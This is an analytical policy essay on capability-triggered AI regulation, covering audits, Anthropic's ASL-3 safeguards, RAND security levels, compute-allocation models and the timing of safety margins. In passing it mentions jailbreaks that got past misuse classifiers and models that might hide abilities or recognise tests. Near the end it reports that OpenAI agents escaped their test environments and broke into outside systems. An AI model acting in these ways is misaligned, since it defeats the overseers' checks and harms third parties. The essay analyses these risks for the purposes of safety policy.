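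Measures of activity won't settle whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic calls the similar increase in lines of code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Google DeepMind's figures show that AI can write most of a company's code without any visible change in the company's rate of progress. A workable trigger would need to specify the measure, the baseline period, the share of the increase that must come from AI, and who decides. Each of these choices could change whether Anthropic counts as having crossed the threshold in 2026.

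### Who tests, who pays and what access changes

Most companies test their own models, often with private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare this to companies "grading their own homework". They propose outside auditors with secure access to confidential information, and describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

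Access at Anthropic let METR see that the private August report was less certain than the public one, and let it include models in its assessment that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. He writes that with only the released models, one could still argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

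METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and people who want slower progress should share it, but the removal means readers have to take METR's central conclusion largely on trust. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

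An auditor who depends on the company for fees has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

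A government institute such as AISI doesn't need fees from the companies it examines. But public money doesn't guarantee careful work, as the July incident showed. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. If a trigger has legal force, the official who decides whether it has been met would also need to see the unredacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies give full audit reports to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

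## Can safeguards be specified before the capability exists?

A capability-triggered rule must specify what a developer has to do when a model becomes dangerous, but its drafters usually have to write it before such a model exists. Drafters concerned about biological weapons, for example, don't yet know which steps a future model will help with, how users will get around its refusals, or what tools will exist to stop them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts this with nuclear power, where risk assessments cover a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. He thinks well-grounded answers about AI may be impossible until models that clearly pose the risk exist.

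### Four ways to write the obligation

Drafters can list the measures a developer must take, state the result it must achieve, ask it for a safety case, or order it to halt until someone approves a safeguard. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

| Form of the obligation | Settled in advance | Left to judgement | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
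| List of measures | What to build and what inspectors check | Whether the measures are enough | The developer complies and the model is still dangerous |
| Required outcome | How much protection the developer must achieve | Which measures to use and whether they work | Nobody can test the outcome, or nobody can achieve it in time |
| Safety case | Which harm the argument must address, and who must be convinced | What counts as good evidence | Reviewers under pressure accept a weak argument |
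| Default halt | What happens if no safeguard is ready | When a safeguard deserves approval | The halt lasts too long, or pressure to end it leads to a poor approval |

If drafters misjudge how well safeguards will work, the consequences depend on whether the rule lists measures or requires an outcome. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Fixing that division, which is similar to listing measures, keeps development on a predictable schedule, but the danger depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Capping the monthly chance of catastrophe, which is a required outcome, limits the danger, but the length of the delay varies.

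A rule that sets both a cap on danger and a deadline may be impossible to meet. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if no safety research were done. A company that put all its compute into safety would need at least 17.2 months to bring the danger under the cap, and the deadline allows 30 months for all of the work. If safety research were half as productive, the company would need about 34 months, and no policy could meet both requirements.

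A rule that requires a halt is the easiest kind to write early, because its drafters don't have to predict anything about safeguards. The difficulty comes later, when someone has to decide whether the developer may resume.

### What Anthropic required for ASL-3 in 2023

Real rules mix these forms. A well-documented example is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic defined in its 2023 policy for models more dangerous than any it had at the time.

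For security, the company mainly stated an outcome. It said that criminals, terrorists and other groups without state backing should be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states should be unable to steal them without significant expense. An appendix listed supporting measures in general terms, such as requiring more than one person to approve sensitive steps and allowing only approved software on staff computers.

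Anthropic also set an outcome that its safeguards against misuse had to achieve. World-class experts would attack them, probably for many dozens of hours per subject, and the safeguards would pass only if the experts failed to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. The company added specific measures, including automated detection of misuse and a duty to keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It also committed to pausing by default and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

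It did not ask for a safety case at this level. It wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

### What changed before ASL-3 came into use

By the time the standard first took effect, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the required outcome for misuse was easier to meet. The 2023 text required the experts to fail, while the May 2025 version required only that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) discloses that testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, and that the company had identified remedies. The word "consistently" mattered because these jailbreaks might have counted as a failed test under the 2023 wording.

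The change had a reasonable basis. Experts had told the company that making a weapon takes a long time and that an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly. The company therefore focused more on universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat the safeguards, and less on tricks that extract a single fact.

The main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of harmful content. In 2023 Anthropic had described such tools as an addition to training the model to refuse, but by 2025 they were central. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the 2023 policy had also required expert testing on chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and on cybersecurity.

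Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. It had foreseen many of them in 2023, including approval by a second person before anyone gets access to the weights. The 2023 summary did not mention another of the controls, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights total a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy them out, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary.

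In the May 2025 policy, the company also said it expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It reported 5.2 per cent. An outsider with access to staff records could easily check that figure, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone could steal the weights.

### Why the higher levels stayed vague

In 2023, Anthropic could only guess what safeguards AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) would require. Its guess was that stealing the model's weights should be prohibitively costly even for a state with help from many employees and the model itself, and that the company would need evidence that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. It expected the security to require new research and several years of planning. In May 2025, Anthropic still planned to describe the ASL-4 safeguards "in a future update", and in 2026 it turned to asking developers for a strong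 argument instead.

The safeguards for ASL-3 were easier to specify because the attackers were human. Anthropic could borrow from ordinary computer security and hire experts to play the attacker. At higher levels, the model is part of the threat. It might hide its abilities during tests, and Anthropic (2026) warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind their own risk assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, found the same problem at other companies. For loss of control, they typically described open research directions instead of safeguards.

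### RAND's security levels

It is easier to specify how strong an attacker the security must withstand. In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* with RAND, a policy research organisation. They defined five security levels by the kind of operation each should usually stop, and suggested measures for reaching them.

| Level | Operation it should usually stop | Rough scale of the operation |
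|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

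Defining protection this way lets a rule keep the same wording while the measures change, and it makes gaps visible. ASL-3 is closest to SL3, since it does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company. But it also does not cover attacks by employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, some of whom would count as insiders at SL3. For models that help with new kinds of weapons or automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", though it says developers need not treat actors bound by a credible safety regime as threats to one another's weights.

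The security levels that matter most are the hardest to test. A company can hire ten professionals to attack its systems for several months, but it can't hire a thousand people with a billion-dollar budget, so an inspector would have to judge SL5 security from the design. AI could also blur the distinctions between levels, because a syndicate whose models do the work of ninety more people could mount something like the attacks SL4 is meant to stop.

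### The case for deciding early, and its costs

The best argument for specifying safeguards early is that some security work takes several years, so a developer cannot wait to start until its model has met the trigger. Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and began implementing the standard before it knew whether its next model would require it. When the tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive, the company could apply the safeguards immediately.

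Specifying safeguards early also reduces bargaining under pressure. Once a model is finished, each week of delay costs revenue, so the developer has the most reason to argue that weaker safeguards will do. A written standard doesn't prevent this, but outsiders can see when the standard changes. For example, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders in the same month that ASL-3 took effect, according to its version history. The SaferAI researchers found that most companies promise to develop safeguards without specifying them, which leaves outsiders little to assess until the danger is close.

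Investors also benefit, because if they know that a company may have to pause, and what it must build before it can resume, they can estimate the cost before they invest. A duty to take "appropriate" measures gives them almost no basis for that estimate.

The main argument against specifying safeguards early is that drafters will often be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better training methods. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict a margin with confidence. Completing an outdated list of safeguards can also give a company false confidence. Mistakes written into law may last because, as Karnofsky notes, each change to a statute brings a new political battle.

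Drafters can reduce these risks in three ways:

- **Scheduled review.** The May 2025 policy required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. This catches outdated measures, but it also gives the company a yearly chance to weaken good ones.
- **Minimum standards.** In 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, while leaving itself free to change the details. A minimum like this is only possible once a working safeguard exists.
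- **Delegated updating.** Karnofsky suggests laws that require general features, such as outside audits, and let companies fill in the rest. He would also create government institutes with limited powers, which legislators could extend or reduce as the institutes gain or lose credibility. Developers would then have less certainty about what they must build.

These replies are fairly convincing for misuse by small groups, since the attackers are familiar and ASL-3 provides a starting point. They are less convincing for models that might act against their developers, because no proven safeguard exists to review or improve.

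### How much does an early commitment cost?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a regulator loses by committing before anyone knows how safety research works. The model covers the period, 18 months at full speed, between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

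The regulator sets the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers. It must keep delays within 12 months and limit how much service customers lose. It does not know which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. The descriptions differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether the danger continues after the period ends, and whether safety work also advances capability. The regulator picks the split whose largest shortfall from the best choice, across the 13 descriptions, is smallest.

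In the ten cases where safety work does not advance capability, committing early raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. When it does, the increase in the worst cases is between 4.8 and 8.4 points, depending on how much service customers may lose and how they are served after the period ends.

The difference comes from what the regulator can know in advance. If safety work doesn't speed up capability research, the regulator knows how much delay and lost service each division will cause, and much the same division is best whether safety research is strong or weak. If safety work does speed up capability research, the division causes less delay and lost service than the regulator allowed for. A better-informed regulator would have used that slack for more safety research.

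Committing early can have little disadvantage and still leave a very high risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan's baseline assumes, the chosen division leaves a 97 per cent chance of catastrophe in one version of the model. Committing early has no disadvantage in that case only because a fully informed regulator, choosing from the same options, could do no better.

Gan's result supports deciding early how much effort to spend on safety. It is much weaker evidence for naming particular safeguards early, because the company in the model commits only to how it divides its compute. Gan also models a single company, assumes a particular relationship between capability and danger, and, for this result, considers only shares of compute that stay constant. The exception matters in practice because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can advance capability and the two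 are hard to tell apart.

### Can anyone make a convincing safety case?

A rule that requires a safety case doesn't have to specify safeguards in advance, but someone still has to judge whether the case is good. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. On this view, auditors would have to judge complicated arguments without agreed principles, while companies pressed them to let progress continue. Westover expects that dangerous development would then continue with the auditors' approval.

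Once a model meets a capability trigger, its developer has a harder time showing that it is safe. The SaferAI researchers describe three common arguments in safety cases: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The developer can no longer use the first. It can still argue that its safeguards prevent misuse by people, as Anthropic did for ASL-3, because experts can imitate the attackers and measure how often they succeed. If the model itself may be the attacker, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence because the model may recognise the tests.

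The best reply to Westover is to combine the safety case with a default halt. If the developer may not continue until it convinces the reviewers, then not knowing how to make a good case leads to a halt. This works only if the reviewers are able to refuse. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case and whether it is adequate. Westover doubts that reviewers would withstand the pressure, and also worries that a halt could last long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first.

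Neither side has evidence from a real safety-case regime for such models. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, on which Gan's figures are based, a regime of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. These numbers are only a judgement, but they show that someone can expect safety cases to help a great deal and still consider them inadequate.

Westover would prefer restrictions that don't depend on judging a particular model, such as barring AI models less than six months old from AI research or capping the compute that companies use for it. Legislators could write these in advance without knowing what a safe model looks like. But they would apply whether or not any model was dangerous, so they would not work as a compromise.

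## What does it cost to act too early or too late?

A rule takes effect too early if its obligations begin while models are still harmless, and too late if they begin after a dangerous model exists. Both mistakes do harm, and the best date for a rule depends on how much harm each would do.

### The costs of acting early

Compliance is the easiest cost to measure, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects figures from other industries. California estimated that businesses would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its 2018 privacy law. Quality-control requirements add an estimated 23 per cent to the cost of concrete and 41 per cent to the cost of steel in nuclear plants. Regulation can also keep products off the market, a loss that doesn't appear in company accounts. According to one estimate, the European Union's data protection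 law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and cut the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third.

Testing costs money even before a rule's obligations begin, and this burden is heavier for small firms. A $2 million trial of biological uplift would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run and 20 per cent to that of a $10 million one. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some laws should take effect only when AI tools can do most of the compliance work, for example by testing a model for no more than $10,000 with error rates of at most 1 per cent. They admit that such a law would start too late if dangerous capabilities arrived before the tools.

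A country that regulates first may also lose ground to rivals, and how much depends on what the rule requires. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, estimates that safety legislation would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. A halt would give up far more of the lead, since the closest rival would need only about a year to catch up, according to an AI Futures Project estimate that Gan uses.

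False alarms can also reduce public trust. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways this could happen. In one, a pause comes too early, people conclude that it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would help. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but even a small one would matter to people who fear the danger most. The pessimist in the earlier example expected safeguards to prevent a loss of 240 if the capability arrived. If a false alarm made developers 10 percentage points less likely to apply them when needed, the expected loss would rise by 24, about half the price of the safeguards.

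### The costs of acting late

Some harms from acting too late are permanent, since nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered epidemic or recall published weights. Controls that come late also have to be broader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. If the model can do AI research, it may also find algorithms that need less hardware, which would weaken any limit on chips.

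The danger can grow quickly while a government hesitates. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If the company pauses for a year at the start and moves its research compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 17, because the company is already running a dangerous model by then and little further danger is left for new safety knowledge to prevent.

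People also come to depend on whatever a late rule would restrict. Under Gan's assumptions about quality and computing power, the monthly value of AI services to customers rises about ninefold over the same 18 months. A government that waits until the end would have to restrict services worth nine times as much, and firms may have reorganised their work around them. The ninefold figure is only an assumption, but restricting the services would plausibly be harder politically by then.

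### A formula for the activation date

Suppose lawmakers have to set the rule's start date in advance. Each month that the rule is in force before the danger begins causes a loss of *a*, and each month of danger without the rule causes a loss of *b*. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that the danger has begun by month *t*.

Postponing the rule by one month saves a if the danger has not begun, and costs b if it has. Lawmakers should therefore keep postponing as long as a(1 − F(t)) is greater than bF(t), and activate the rule when the two are equal:

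F(t) = a/(a + b).

Shops use the same formula to decide how many newspapers to order when unsold copies are worthless.

Suppose the date when a danger begins is normally distributed around month 24, with a standard deviation of 8 months. If starting the rule a month too late does as much harm as starting it a month too early, the rule should start when the chance that the danger has begun reaches one half, at month 24. If a month too late does 20 times as much harm, the rule should start when that chance reaches 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. This is at about month 10.65, more than a year earlier.

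| Activation date | Expected months too early | Expected months too late | Expected cost if a = 1 and b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 24.0 | Almost none | 24.1 |
| Month 10.65 | 13.5 | 0.16 | 16.7 |
| Month 24 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 67.0 |

With these costs, waiting until the most likely date is nearly three times as expensive as acting immediately. Greater uncertainty makes the best start date even earlier. With a standard deviation of 12 months, it would be month 4.

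The danger may also never arrive. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance of ever arriving should halve F at every date, which moves the best date from month 10.65 to month 13.5. With a 5 per cent chance, the best date is about month 37, and below 4.8 per cent the rule should never begin. Two people can therefore disagree widely about whether the danger will arrive and still choose dates only a few months apart, unless one of them thinks it very unlikely.

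A capability trigger starts obligations based on evidence instead of on a fixed date. If it detected the danger perfectly and safeguards took effect immediately, lawmakers would act neither too early nor too late. That would eliminate the entire expected cost of 16.7, so the trigger would be worth having if running it cost less than that. Real triggers make errors, but the same formula applies. If a trigger's timing has a standard deviation of 2 months, lawmakers should set it to fire about 3.3 months before the estimated start of the danger, which gives an expected cost of 4.2. This safety margin doesn't include the time needed to build safeguards.

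In the formula, every late month is equally bad. If the danger grows as steeply as it does in Gan's scenario, the harm from each late month starts small and becomes enormous, so a single value of b is a poor summary.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

As b rises, the best date moves closer to today. In the example, the best date is month 5.4 if a late month is 100 times as bad as an early one, and today if it is more than about 740 times as bad. If b has no limit, any chance of danger justifies acting now, however bad the effects of acting early. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle.

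The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that "it leads in no direction at all". Inaction, strict regulation and every option in between create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them.

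The objection applies to AI. If b is infinite because AI might kill everyone, an opponent of regulation can reply that a is infinite too, because delaying AI might forfeit cures that would save billions of people. The fraction a/(a + b) then has no definite value, so the formula can't give a date. Anyone who uses the formula has to defend a finite estimate of how much worse it is to act too late than too early.

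A weaker form of the precautionary principle is still defensible. Sunstein's earlier Cato Institute article, *Paralyzing Principle*, explains that the weak form covers only serious or irreversible damage and does not reverse the burden of proof. A capability-triggered rule that requires developers to rule out a dangerous capability is stronger than that, but it can still give clear guidance if developers know what proof would be enough.

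### The option value of waiting

Irreversibility matters even when the possible loss is finite. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), examines the development of wild land, which is hard to restore. That paper and work by Claude Henry the same year introduced the economic concept of quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

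For example, suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20 per cent. Publishing now has an expected value of 2. If a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 9, waiting has an expected value of 7.2, because the developer would publish only if the model proved harmless.

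The same reasoning can count against regulation, because money spent on a policy can also be unrecoverable. The OECD gives the example of investment in fishing fleets, since a trawler has few other uses. Suppose a law would make developers spend 20 on specialised security, which would prevent a loss of 60 if a danger is real and be useless otherwise. If there is a one-half chance that the danger is real, acting now is worth 10 on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would settle whether it is real. If a real danger would cause 10 of the 60 in losses during that year, waiting is worth 15. But if it would cause 30, waiting is worth only 5, and the government should act now.

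Regulation can also be hard to reverse for political reasons. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, and that enforcing a pause could require a powerful apparatus of control. Option value is therefore a reason to prefer measures that are easy to undo and that produce information, such as testing, temporary restrictions and preparation. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended preparing ways to verify an agreement with China, to "create option value" for later cooperation on automated AI research.

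Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which requires people to develop or use the technology on a larger scale. A complete halt prevents learning by doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a regulator does not know how a company learns, the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's growth rate that changes as evidence arrives. Before its trigger is met, a capability-triggered rule lets developers keep learning by doing, as a speed limit does, but it does not slow them down.

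### The best case for each side

Bostrom makes the best case that acting too early is a worse mistake than acting too late. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom counts only people alive now and supposes that superintelligence would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33 per cent.

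Bostrom still recommends waiting in many cases, because safety research can lower the risk. The delays he favors are mostly modest, often a few months or years. He expects research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He would therefore often move quickly until then and pause briefly before full deployment, since researchers would learn less during an earlier pause.

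Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and the question of whether people consent to the gamble. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree to it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is one component of a fuller view, not the position he would endorse all things considered. Like the forecasts of deaths from disease, the calculation is mainly an argument against a long pause, not against safeguards.

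The strongest argument that acting too late is worse than acting too early is that dangerous capabilities are unpredictable and the consequences of a late response are irreversible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that nobody can reliably predict when these capabilities will appear, so governments should set conservative limits and stop before anyone trains a system that has them. Carlsmith adds that restraint gets harder with time, because better algorithms let any computing power outside the regime do more. He also argues that people who oppose restraint, yet admit that human survival could realistically require it, are in effect planning to die in that case.

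The case for the treaty proposal is weakest on cost. The proposal accepts that even a five-year pause might not be long enough, so the losses from acting early could continue for a very long time. The case therefore holds only if the losses from acting too late (b) are very large compared with those from acting too early (a), or if the danger is close.

### The facts that divide them

The most important factual question is probably how much safety research achieves during a delay. In Bostrom's basic model, people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, or about 0.2 per cent a month. A month's delay to superintelligence therefore saves existing lives on balance if it lowers the chance of a fatal catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Delay would then be worthwhile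 if the chance of catastrophe were above about 2.5 per cent. If research were a tenth as productive, the chance would need to exceed roughly 20 to 25 per cent.

Gan's two papers estimate the danger and the cost to customers, assuming safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply.

| Policy during the 18-month scenario | Chance of catastrophe | Services that customers lose |
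|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| Move compute from customers to safety research, with no delay | 51% | 11.5% of the total over the 18 months |
| Do only safety research for 7.5 months, then resume | 8% | 4.1% of the total over five years |
| Do only safety research for a year, then resume with all spare compute on safety | 2% | 13% of the total over five years |

The five-year totals understate how much the delays would hurt customers. Customers would lose about half the value of the first two years under the 7.5-month delay, and all of it under the year-long one. People who think the danger is smaller would also expect less benefit. Gan estimates that if the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, moving compute away from customers would reduce it to 14 per cent.

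These results come from one scenario and assume that safety research works. If it didn't, slowing down could increase the danger by keeping risky models in use for longer. One of Gan's rules, which reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning there will be. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that if progress is gradual, then once the threshold is near, people will only have to look at what existing systems can do, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Waiting would then bring better evidence and more political support. In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then covers half of its range in three months, so a government that extrapolated from the first year would badly underestimate the rise.

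What happens after a pause is uncertain too. Bostrom fears that chips and algorithms would keep improving during it, leading to explosive progress when it ends. But in Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because faster progress afterward means the company spends less time at each dangerous level. Gan notes that this result could reverse if the danger of each advance rises more than in proportion to its speed.

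Acting too early could mean losing a lead over rivals, which matters more if the lead would have lasted. RAND describes two views. In one, rivals invest and imitate, so an early advantage in advanced AI fades. In the other, the leader could entrench itself permanently. If the second view is right, losing the lead would be irreversible. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. But a leader that slows down would not necessarily lose its lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models available to copy or steal would be less capable.

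## Will the trigger leave enough time to act?

AI keeps improving while people test a model, argue about the results and build safeguards, so a trigger can detect the right capability and still fire too late. Drafters can allow for the delay by setting the threshold below the level they consider dangerous. How far below depends on how long the response takes and how quickly models improve.

### Where the time goes

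If a developer tests only every three months, a model may be above the threshold for almost three months before anyone knows. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries about how much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

Someone then has to interpret the results. Anthropic announced in November that its models had met its threshold for automated research, but METR thought they might have met it four months earlier, in mid-July.

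Building the safeguards usually takes longest. Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and activated the safeguards seven months later. It expected the security for the next level to need several years of planning.

A regulator also needs time, if only to hear the developer's objections. If no law exists when the danger appears, the delay is much longer. Leicht points out that passing a bill can take longer than developing a new generation of models.

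### How large a safety margin?

Suppose that measured capability doubles every d months, that developers test every k months, and that safeguards take s months to build. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold the day after a test. Nobody finds out for k months, and the safeguards aren't ready for another s months. By then the best model's capability is 2^((k + s)/d) times the threshold. For the safeguards to be ready in time, drafters have to divide the dangerous level by that number:

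threshold = dangerous level / 2^((k + s)/d).

If developers test a model every three months and need nine months to build safeguards, up to a year can pass between the model crossing the threshold and the safeguards being ready. If capability doubles every four months, it can double three times in that year, so the threshold must be an eighth of the dangerous level. For example, if a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, the obligations have to begin when it can complete five-hour tasks.

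Four months is a realistic doubling time for the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it between 3.9 and 5.5 months, depending on whether the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, or closed. If the doubling time were 5.5 months, task length would grow by a factor of about 4.5 in a year, instead of 8.

| Change to the example | Dangerous level divided by threshold |
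|---|---|
| No change | 8 |
| Monthly tests | 5.7 |
| Preparation in advance cuts the building time to three months | 2.8 |
| Four extra months to interpret results and reach a decision | 16 |
| Safeguards take three years | About 860 |

Preparing safeguards in advance helps more than frequent testing because most of the delay comes from building them. A trigger is useless for safeguards that take years to build. If the length of tasks models can do grows 860-fold in that time, a trigger meant to have the safeguards ready for 40-hour tasks would have to be set at tasks of less than three minutes, which models could do long ago. Work on those safeguards therefore has to start without waiting for evidence of danger.

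Even an ordinary margin can put the threshold below what existing models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. If someone thinks the danger begins at 40 hours and the trigger is set at five to leave time to act, existing models have already passed it. The rule would then require safeguards immediately, so making it conditional would not benefit people who doubt the danger.

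A margin also weakens the compromise in less extreme cases. In the earlier cost example, the doubter gave the capability a 5 per cent chance of arriving and valued the rule at 4.5. That value assumed developers would buy safeguards only if the capability arrived. With a margin, they also buy safeguards if a model reaches the lower threshold and progress then stops. If the doubter gives the lower threshold a 20 per cent chance of being reached, the expected cost of safeguards rises from 2.5 to 10, and the rule is worth −3. The doubter accepts the rule only if that chance is below 14 per cent.

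Drafters can recover some of this support by splitting the obligation. Developers would have to start building safeguards when a model reached the lower threshold, but would not have to restrict its release or stop training until it reached the dangerous level.

### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes smooth growth. If one new model is four times as capable as the trend predicts, the factor of 8 has to become 32. Developers can also get more from a model they have already tested by giving it better tools or more time to reason. If this doubles what the model can do, it uses up four of the twelve months the margin was supposed to provide.

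An inaccurate test can use up almost all of the time available to act. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, or 5.5 times the central estimate. If the upper figure were right, the model would be almost ten months further along than it appeared.

Faster progress is the biggest problem, because halving the doubling time squares the factor, which in the example would rise from 8 to 64. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that lawmakers can't safely extrapolate from an older trend.

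Slower progress makes a trigger much easier to use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. In the example, the doubling time would then be eight months, and a factor of 2.8 would be enough. But the model's assumptions rule out runaway acceleration driven by software alone, the case that worries pessimists most.

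Much of the disagreement about whether a trigger can work is therefore about speed. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about extinction expect human-level AI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. They can reasonably expect to have time to react after the first clear evidence of danger.

### Internal use, theft and open-weight models

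If a trigger applies only when a company releases a model, the company may already have been using the model for months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

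A release trigger is even less suitable for automated AI research, since all of that work happens inside the company. By the release date, a model may already have helped to build its successor. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was withholding new frontier models from general release until its classifiers against misuse improved. A rule about releases would not stop a company from using withheld models in its own research.

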